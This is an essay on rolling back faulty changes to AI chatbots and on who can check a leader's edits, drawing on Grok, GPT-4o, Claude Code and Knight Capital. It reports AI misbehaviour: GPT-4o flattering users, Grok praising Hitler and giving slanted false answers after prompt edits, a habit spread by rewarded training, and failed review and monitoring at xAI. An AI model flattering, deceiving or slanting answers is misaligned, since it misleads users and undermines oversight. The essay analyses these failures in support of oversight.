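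Sometimes there is no better version to go back to. When Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions, for example, xAI had no earlier Grok 4 without this behavior, so it patched the prompt. The Decoder found a note in the prompt that read "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". A patch is reasonable as a stopgap until the model is fixed, or while a slow rollback is under way, as with OpenAI's flattering model.

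Scaling back a fix keeps whatever was right about it. In September 2026, some ChatGPT users complained that it addressed them by name in nearly every response, and OpenAI told the model to use names less often. One user then reported that GPT-6.2 had not used their name in six conversations (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*). Another got generic pet names instead of a preferred nickname. OpenAI's Justin Bleuel admitted that the company had "overcorrected" and said a fix was coming.

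OpenAI has not said whether it deleted the instruction or softened it. Deleting it might bring back September's complaint. But OpenAI wrote the instruction for the previous model, so the new model may not need it. Testing the new model without the instruction would show whether it does.

A ranking multiplier is easier to reduce than an instruction because it is a number. Twitter's engineers could turn Musk's multiplier down, but to weaken an instruction such as "never mention other brands", engineers have to write a new sentence, which needs the same tests as any other change.

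### How long have bad changes stayed live?

These times come from the companies' own accounts:

| Change | Went live | Ended | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's retired instructions | July 7, 2025, about 11 PM | July 8, 3:13 PM, when xAI switched off the public bot | About 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's flattering update | Rollout complete April 25, 2025 | Rollback begun April 28, taking about 24 hours | About 4 days |
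| Claude Code's cap on message length | April 16, 2026 | April 20, when Anthropic removed the line | 4 days |
| Claude Code's forgetfulness bug | March 26, 2026 | April 10, when Anthropic released a repair | 15 days |
| Claude Code's lower default reasoning | March 4, 2026 | April 7, when Anthropic raised the default again | 34 days |

One screenshot of Grok praising Hitler was enough to show a fault, because no such reply is acceptable. But a programming tool makes mistakes every day, so a user who gets a bad result can't tell whether the tool has become worse.

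The company has the same difficulty. Suppose it normally gets 200 complaints a day about quality, with a standard deviation of 40, and a new bug adds 20 more. On any one day, the increase is only half a standard deviation. Averaging over *n* days shrinks the random variation to 40/√n, so the increase reaches two standard deviations when

20 = 2 × 40 / √n, or n = 16 days

The company can spot a problem much more easily if it sorts complaints by the type of session they come from. If the resumed sessions affected by Claude Code's bug normally produce 10 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 5, an extra 20 is four standard deviations above normal and stands out on the first day. Hilton similarly recommends reporting errors separately for each version of the software.

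The harm caused by the cap on message length was also hard to notice, but the cap lasted only four days, probably because Anthropic's engineers were already investigating complaints about the earlier changes.

Better code review could also shorten these delays. Anthropic later gave two of its models the code containing the forgetfulness bug, along with the related code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it was a single bug, and the engineers already knew which change to give the models.

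A leader's attention probably makes engineers even more likely to undo a fix with visible faults than one whose faults go unnoticed, because public outrage embarrasses the leader, who then wants the fix removed.

### Why a model is harder to restore than code

Engineers may be right to undo one change and still see little improvement because another is still causing problems. Anthropic raised Claude Code's default reasoning on April 7, but the forgetfulness bug continued until April 10. A user affected by both could have concluded on April 8 that the reversal had failed. After April 10, Claude Code was free of faults for only six days before Anthropic introduced the third, a cap on message length.

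Stored data is another obstacle. Suppose a new version of the shopping assistant keeps customer notes in a new format. If the engineers restore the old version, it can't read the notes. Hilton solves this kind of problem by making the change in three steps. The engineers first release a version that behaves like the old one but can also read the new format. They then convert the notes, and release the new features last. If those features fail, the engineers can return to the intermediate version without converting the notes back.

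The notes may also be wrong. A flattering assistant might record that a customer has an excellent business plan, and an honest one would later read this as fact. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends being ready to restore a saved copy of the memory. Restoring it also erases any useful notes made since the copy was saved.

Undoing a fix is also harder when the assistant acts on the outside world, because some of its actions can't be reversed. Engineers can cancel a mistaken order, but they can't take back an email that a customer has already read. The paper therefore recommends identifying irreversible actions before release and controlling them more strictly.

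### How a rollback made Knight Capital's losses worse

Old instructions can also survive in unused code, as they did in Grok. The best documented example is from August 1, 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of a system that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. Part of the firm's attempted repair made the failure worse.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, the trouble began years earlier:

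1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which no longer had a working way to stop.
3. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code for a stock exchange program that would start on August 1. Orders for the program carried a marker that activated the new code. The same marker had once activated Power Peg.
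4. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. Knight received 212 marked orders from customers and made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

While searching for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Customers' orders still carried the marker, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The old code was safe only with orders that lacked the marker, so a safe rollback also required removing the marker.

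If engineers have changed a chatbot's model since they last used a prompt, restoring that prompt creates a combination that nobody has tested.

Knight should have switched the system off. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the system ran. But the SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff had also missed a warning before trading opened, when Knight's software sent a group of them 97 emails mentioning Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

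Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013). The SEC's order doesn't mention pressure from a leader. It shows only that a rollback can be dangerous when engineers don't know what the old version depends on.

### What bad answers leave behind

Even a perfect rollback doesn't remove what a system has already published. After Grok posted offensive replies and called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, xAI deleted the old instructions and reran the posts that had prompted the replies to check that the problem was gone. But the name had already become a popular joke online.

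When users asked the new model, Grok 4, for its surname, it sometimes answered "MechaHitler." xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Grok had no surname and so searched the web, where it found the "MechaHitler" meme. Removing the old instructions could not prevent this because the new model was reading about the old one's behavior.

xAI patched the prompt again. The new text told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own "identity, behavior, or preferences" and to avoid searching X or the web in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked". This instruction is much broader than the surname problem. It might, for example, discourage Grok from looking up accurate reports about its public bot's behavior on July 8.

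Old answers can also return through training. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this partly to training that rewarded metaphors about such creatures in an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions.

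At those shares, if 10,000 responses contain 300 mentions of goblins, about 200 come from the 250 Nerdy responses and 100 from the other 9,750. If OpenAI switches off the Nerdy personality, about 100 mentions remain. Some are presumably appropriate, such as those in answers about fantasy games, but others come from a habit that has spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread such a habit, especially when that training reuses the model's own outputs. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before the company found the cause.

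Goblins are harmless, but flattering or politically slanted answers could spread in the same way. Engineers who undo a bad change should therefore also find the outputs it produced and keep them out of future training. They have to filter carefully, since removing every text about goblins would also remove fairy tales.

### When people object to a reversal

Some users will like whatever the engineers take away. OpenAI discovered this on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) noted that users got no notice period. Users protested, and the next day chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for subscribers. By August 12 it was available to all paying users.

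OpenAI (2026) confirms that it withdrew GPT-4o and then restored it, explaining that some subscribers preferred the model's warmth and needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day, but that could still be about 700,000 people, based on the 700 million who used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025.

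Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 13 percent expressed dependence on GPT-4o for work and similar tasks, and 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7 percent demanded rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. This suggests that the way OpenAI withdrew the model caused some of the anger, although the study can't show that it did.

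Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28 percent said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Neither study shows what typical users thought, because both looked only at people who joined the campaign. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o suggests that engineers should undo a bad fix quickly, before people get used to it, although the withdrawal itself did not reverse a bad fix. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI withdrew it, while the flattering update of April 2025 had been fully live for only three days when the rollback began. If a fault is mild, a company can also let users choose the old behavior for a while. It shouldn't do this with a dangerous fault just because some people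 like it, as users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model.

Colleagues may object as well. Visser, a reliability engineer, once rolled a website back to its last good version because the people who had written the faulty code were asleep nine time zones away. It was the site's first rollback in a decade. Other engineers were outraged because the rollback also removed their work, which had to wait another week, and some missed deadlines. Smaller releases reduce this problem because each rollback affects fewer people.

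### What to prepare beforehand

To undo a fix, engineers need a saved earlier version that they know they can restore. They need more than the old prompt. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* also lists settings, the versions of connected tools, and any steps needed to make stored memory readable again. The model has to be available too. Wu notes that OpenAI never offered outside programmers a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o. The last fixed version dates from November 2024, so programmers who relied on the later one couldn't return to that exact version.

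Engineers also need to practice rollbacks. Hilton advises any team that hasn't done one for a few weeks to do one while everything is working, to see whether it succeeds. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a 2016 YouTube outage in which engineers tried a risky way of reducing the load on the system. It didn't fix the fault, and it set off further failures. A practice run also shows how long a rollback takes. If it takes 24 hours, as it did for GPT-4o, the engineers know they will need a stopgap.

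The team should write down in advance what will trigger a reversal, because people in the middle of a failure tend to want a few more minutes to find the cause. For the shopping assistant, the rules might be:

| What happens | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives one customer dangerous advice, such as how to open a damaged battery | Switch it off immediately |
| It fails more than 5 of 100 routine questions in two test runs | Restore the previous version |
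| Complaints double and nobody finds the cause within an hour | Restore the previous version |
| The fault continues or gets worse after a rollback | Switch it off |

A rule like the last one could have limited the damage at Knight. A program can also apply some rules automatically. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it. Such a control could have stopped the trading within moments.

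The company should name one person who may restore the previous version or switch the feature off without asking the leader, who may be unreachable or may see reversing the requested fix as defiance. This person should be able to take only those two actions, since a new patch needs testing. They should tell the leader immediately afterward. According to Hilton, nobody at Google treats a rollback as an attack on the team that made the change or asks for a justification, as long as the record describes the problem.

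The company needs a deputy for nights and weekends too. xAI's engineers updated Grok's code at about 11 PM and noticed the bad replies the next morning.

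## Who can check a leader who wants a fix?

A company can let one person undo a fix without asking the leader, but the leader can still fire that person. Review procedures have the same weakness. Suppose the headphone firm requires two engineers to approve every edit to its shopping assistant's prompt. An engineer who skips the approval may be fired, but the chief executive can tell both engineers to approve an edit by noon without breaking the rule.

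In May 2025, when xAI blamed an unnamed employee for Grok's remarks about South Africa, a Rolling Stone writer asked the bot whether the employee was really Musk. Grok answered that Musk "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern", according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok's answer isn't evidence about who made the edit, but it does point to a limit of approval procedures. They catch people who act without permission, so they don't check an owner who gives that permission.

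### What became of xAI's promises?

xAI announced three safeguards the day after that incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review. And a team would watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

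When xAI promised new checks on prompt changes, it admitted that it already had a review process and that somebody had circumvented it. The employee it blamed in February had also made an edit without approval. So for at least three months, xAI employees were supposed to have prompt changes reviewed, but the software did not force them to. As VentureBeat noted, the company didn't explain how the later edit had got past review, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the new checks would fix the problem.

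When the promises were seriously tested in July, publication worked in part. The "politically incorrect" line appeared in the public history on the day xAI added it, so outsiders could quickly connect it to Musk's complaint. But the old instructions that xAI later blamed were missing from that history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison called xAI's manual publishing of prompts "clearly not adequate" and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

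Monitoring did worse. The retired instructions were active for 16 hours. Sixteen members of Congress later wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times within an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office). A monitoring team reading a random 1 percent of replies would have had a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one of those 100. Perhaps nobody was reading Grok's replies, or the people who were had no authority to switch the bot off.

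It is harder to say whether the promise about review failed. The July 6 edit may have gone through review as the rules required. Musk had told the public two days earlier that Grok was much improved, and a reviewer would have needed some courage to object. The members of Congress asked which checks xAI had added after May, whether it had followed different processes for the May and July updates, and whether anyone had seen warning signs beforehand. The answers would help show whether anyone reviewed the edit. xAI needs a stricter procedure if nobody did, but one would probably have changed nothing if somebody reviewed the edit and approved it.

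In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, and found no such transparency at Google DeepMind or Meta. As of September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed no update to the prompts since November 18, 2025, although the company was still using the site and had updated the code for X's feed there on September 10, 2026. The prompts are still public but probably out of date, because xAI had released a newer model, Grok 4.3, by July 2026 and is unlikely to have run it on exactly the old text.

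In 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. xAI last updated the public history of Grok's prompts six weeks before the flood of sexualized images on X, so that history doesn't show whether the company edited Grok's instructions during the scandal.

### What can outsiders see?

Outsiders can still test the system without its current prompt. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) repeatedly asked chatbots from four companies to rate the scientific credibility of three statements from 0 to 100. One was a basic finding of evolutionary biology, and another was a refuted theory of inheritance. The third started from real biology and drew the unsupported conclusion that ethnic groups have genetic interests that migration threatens. They tested each chatbot through both its ordinary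 website and the interface that outside programmers use.

All the chatbots rated the first two statements sensibly. Grok's rating of the third changed within two weeks, but only on the website:

| Dates in 2025 | Grok 4 on the website | Grok 4 through the programmers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| October 27 to November 3 | Average 33, ranging from 10 to 92 | Average 25 |
| November 8 to 11 | Average 71, nearly always 70 to 75 | Average 25 |

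Scarso and colleagues call this a silent patch and point out that on November 7 Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts. But a change of model would also explain the jump to 71, without any edit to the prompt. xAI (2025) wrote in announcing Grok 4.1 that it had quietly moved a growing share of users to early versions of that model from November 1 to 14. Later that month, one version of Grok 4.1 gave the statement 75 through the API, while Grok 4 still gave it 24. The tests showed that something had changed, and roughly when, but they couldn't show what had changed or who wanted the change.

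xAI's quiet rollout was also good engineering in one respect, because the company released the model in stages and compared it with the old one on live traffic. Users preferred the new version in about 65 percent of comparisons. But a preference test may not reveal that a model has begun to rate a racist theory as fairly credible, and outsiders had no way to know which version they were testing.

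The study is limited because it covers one false claim and the researchers collected the website's answers by hand. It also found large gaps at other companies. For example, GPT-4.1 gave the claim about 35 through the programmers' interface and 13 on the website. Such unannounced differences are common in the industry, and nothing in the study ties them to a leader. But the study shows that an auditor who uses only the programmers' interface, as most researchers do, can miss a change that affects millions of people.

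Outside tests can also miss a brief change. The July 6 edit was live for about two days, so a researcher who tests Grok once every two weeks would have had about a one-in-seven chance of testing it in that time. A dated record of every change would include the edit no matter how briefly it was live.

Auditors also have trouble checking a fix when the old version is no longer available. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compared how Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 answered questions about abortion from users who had revealed their politics. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), with refusals counted as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, which looks like almost no change. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's answers to the same kind of user averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending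 on how often the user had pressed for an answer. This comparison was possible only because the paper's author had tested Grok 3 and saved the conversations, and an auditor who thinks of a better question today can't put it to Grok 3.

Companies could solve this by keeping each withdrawn version, with its prompt and settings, and running it for auditors on request. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend that developers retain activity logs and system documentation and give incident investigators access to the system itself.

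### What does X's published code leave out?

Reading what X has published about its feed is a poor way to catch a leader's hotfix, even though X has published far more than most platforms have. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 release, which has about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision backward to whatever produced it, ignoring old code that the current feed no longer uses. Their tracing ended at 13 places where the running code depends on something X did not publish.

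The 30 ranking weights are among the pieces missing from X's published code. The code sets every weight to zero, and if X really used those values, the weighted sum that ranks posts would be zero for every post. X keeps the real values in settings it can change while the feed is running. If an engineer raised one of them because an owner had complained, the published code would not change.

The release also lacks the model that predicts users' reactions and Grok's instructions for labeling posts. One of those labels records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, X uses it only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But they couldn't check what other systems do with the label. It is a little like the "author_is_elon" label of 2023, which was probably for counting too and also made people suspicious.

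X has legitimate reasons to withhold some of this. Spammers would be grateful for the exact thresholds of a spam filter. Bekavac and Mayer therefore recommend more limited steps, such as publishing the values in use, marking dead code, and updating the release whenever the live system changes. (xAI's GitHub page also lists a separate repository for the feed, which the audit did not cover.)

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts and found that 89 percent wanted some transparency, and more than half wanted information when a system is updated. Most (73 percent) also accepted that publishing prompts could create security problems. The general public may care less about transparency, because the sample was small and consisted mostly of frequent users, only 12 percent of whom didn't know system prompts existed.

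Only 27 percent of participants wanted to see the full text, while 23 percent preferred a summary. A summary would be easier to read but much less useful for checking a leader. xAI could have summarized its July 6 edit as "Grok now treats media sources more critically", and few people would have objected.

### Who inside the company can refuse?

People inside the company can see the edit before it does harm, so in principle they are better placed than outsiders to stop it, but their independence depends on who pays them.

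Two-person approval guards against carelessness better than it guards against pressure from a leader. Suppose a reviewer approves a bad edit by mistake 30 percent of the time. If two reviewers judge it independently, both will approve it only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if the reviewers know the owner wants the edit and each approves it 90 percent of the time, it gets through 81 percent of the time. Adding a third reviewer under the same pressure lowers this only to 73 percent. The procedure is still worth having to catch mistakes, but to reliably stop an edit the owner wants, it needs reviewers who can safely say no.

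A company can make an effective check more likely by choosing one reviewer from a department that doesn't report to the executive who wants the change. It can also let the leader overrule the reviewers, but only in writing. Many leaders would be uncomfortable signing a statement like "Release this although 9 of the 41 test answers changed." Some would sign it anyway, but others would ask what the nine answers were.

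A log of changes makes it harder to deny what was done, though it can't stop anyone from doing it. It should record the exact text of each edit, who asked for it, who wrote it, who approved it and what the tests found. Engineers should not be able to delete entries, and somebody outside the engineering department should hold a copy. With such a log, xAI could have settled most of the questions about July 2025 in an afternoon. A company that expects embarrassing entries may prefer not to keep a log, so this is probably the check that most needs to be required by law.

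**A safety team with a veto** is a stronger check, at least formally. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that test results can stop a release. But there is no sign that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to release the model and was overruled. If he agreed with the safety team, the decision shows that OpenAI takes its tests seriously, but not that the team could have overruled him. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the same team could block a one-line prompt edit that Altman wanted by the evening.

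xAI tests its new models too. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) from xAI describes safety tests for potential abuse, worrying tendencies and dangerous knowledge. That same month Grok was flattering Musk in public. Whatever caused the flattery, tests of a new model do little to control edits that engineers make afterward.

**A board of directors** can dismiss a chief executive. It meets too rarely to review hotfixes, but it could read the log every quarter and ask about the leader's own requests. However, a founder who controls most of the votes can usually replace the directors. Even a board with formal control may have to reverse a dismissal. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

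That leaves **employees who object**. Devin Kim, the former engineer who is suing xAI over his dismissal, alleges that he repeatedly warned the company's leaders about weak safeguards and lost his job shortly before he was due to present safety findings to them. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. xAI had not publicly responded to his claims when Mullick (2026) reported them in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*.

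According to Mullick, Kim mainly blames xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, not Musk, in the lawsuit. Kim alleges that Ba put speed and capability ahead of safety and retaliated against employees who wanted stronger safeguards. If that is true, an executive below the owner can silence objections too, and the owner may never hear them. A complaint route that ends with the objector's own manager is useless in such a case, so complaints should go to the board or to someone outside the company.

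### Would the law require anything?

Lawmakers wrote the new AI laws mainly with much larger disasters in mind than a rude or politically slanted chatbot.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The largest of them must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves it to each large developer to explain how it decides what is substantial.

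SB 53 roughly defines a critical safety incident as harm from one of these catastrophic risks, an injury or death after someone tampers with a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days. The July 6 edit added a few sentences, did not change the model's weights and injured nobody. If SB 53 had been in force, the developer would almost certainly not have had to report the edit or the praise of Hitler.

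The other laws differ in detail but leave much the same gap:

| Law | Main duties | Would an edit like xAI's trigger them? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois's SB 315, in effect from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | No, though an auditor might later ask about it if the company's framework covers prompts |
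| The EU's AI Act | Assess systemic risks from the most powerful models; report serious incidents | Probably not for the edit; arguable for the praise of Hitler |
| The EU's Digital Services Act | Very large platforms assess risks to society every year and before launching features likely to affect those risks critically | Possibly, because Grok posts publicly on X |

In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first in any state to require independent audits of whether a developer follows its own framework. An independent auditor could be very useful for checking a leader because they don't work for the leader, although the company usually pays them. But if the framework doesn't mention prompt edits, the auditor has nothing to check them against.

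Serious incidents under the AI Act include deaths, serious damage to someone's health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A lawyer could try to argue that antisemitic abuse is such a breach, but that would be much harder to argue for a slanted answer about political violence. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* notes that the act's duties for general-purpose models concern transparency and systemic risk, not political content.

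The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering the cases in which Musk's wishes affected X. It requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine what users see, and a multiplier of 1,000 for the owner's posts would surely be one of them. These duties did not yet apply to Twitter in February 2023. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a feed works, and approved researchers can ask for unpublished data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access they were entitled to. It has also opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok in the EU. The act has some force, but enforcement takes months or years, and the Twitter multiplier did most of its damage in two days.

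SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. It came into force after Kim's dismissal, so his lawsuit relies on older California labor laws. The new protection is mainly for people who work on catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't cover an engineer who refused to write "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" into a prompt.

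Older, more general laws have had more effect on xAI so far. New Mexico is suing under its consumer law, for example, and a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses may be able to sue for defamation. These laws apply to the harm a change does, however small the change, but they can punish a reckless fix only after it has hurt someone.

The law could close much of the gap by requiring companies with very large audiences to publish every change to a public chatbot's system prompt within a day, and to keep the internal log for several years. This would take little work, since the company already has the text. The rule would not cover further training, which a company can use to produce the same slant without changing the prompt.

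### Isn't it the owner's product?

There is a reasonable case that nobody should check a leader in this way. Newspaper owners have long chosen their papers' politics. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its feed as expression that the Constitution protects. It has not decided whether the Constitution also protects a chatbot's answers. Somebody has to decide how Grok talks about politics, and an engineer doesn't obviously have a better claim to do so than the man who paid for it. Users who dislike the result can use another chatbot.

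An owner may also be correcting a real slant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites research in which 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quadrant of a well-known political questionnaire. The questionnaire is a crude measure, and another study the paper cites found that models that lean left on questionnaires took moderate positions on real Swiss referendums. Still, it isn't absurd for an owner who sees the first result to want a more conservative chatbot. If xAI openly sold Grok as a conservative assistant, it would be doing roughly what a conservative newspaper does.

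According to the same study, chatbots differ from newspapers in an important way. Anyone can buy a newspaper and criticize it because every reader gets the same text, but a chatbot writes a different answer for each user, and no user can see what it tells the others. Users can't leave over a change they don't know about. An owner's right to choose a chatbot's politics is therefore a good argument for disclosure, because critics and customers have rights too.

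The argument is also much weaker when the harm falls on people who never chose the product, because an owner can accept risks to the company's reputation or profits but has no right to accept risks on other people's behalf. The woman whom Grok wrongly identified as Cindy Steinberg had not agreed to let Musk set its tone. Neither had the women whose photographs it edited to remove their clothes. On Twitter, people who wanted to read their friends' posts got Musk's instead.

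Facts also limit what a leader can legitimately ask of an assistant. The chief executive of the headphone firm is entitled to an assistant that recommends only the firm's own products, and this will hardly shock customers, but no owner should have it tell them that a rival's safe charger will catch fire. Musk was likewise free to want a Grok that argued for conservative policies, but the July 6 edit made it give a false answer about which side had been more violent.

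In many cases, checking an edit doesn't conflict with the owner's rights. An overcorrection usually does things the leader never asked for, such as moving a third of Grok's political answers to the left. A reviewer can run the tests and report "this fixes your answer and changes 30 others" without overruling the owner, who can still release the edit but will know what it does.
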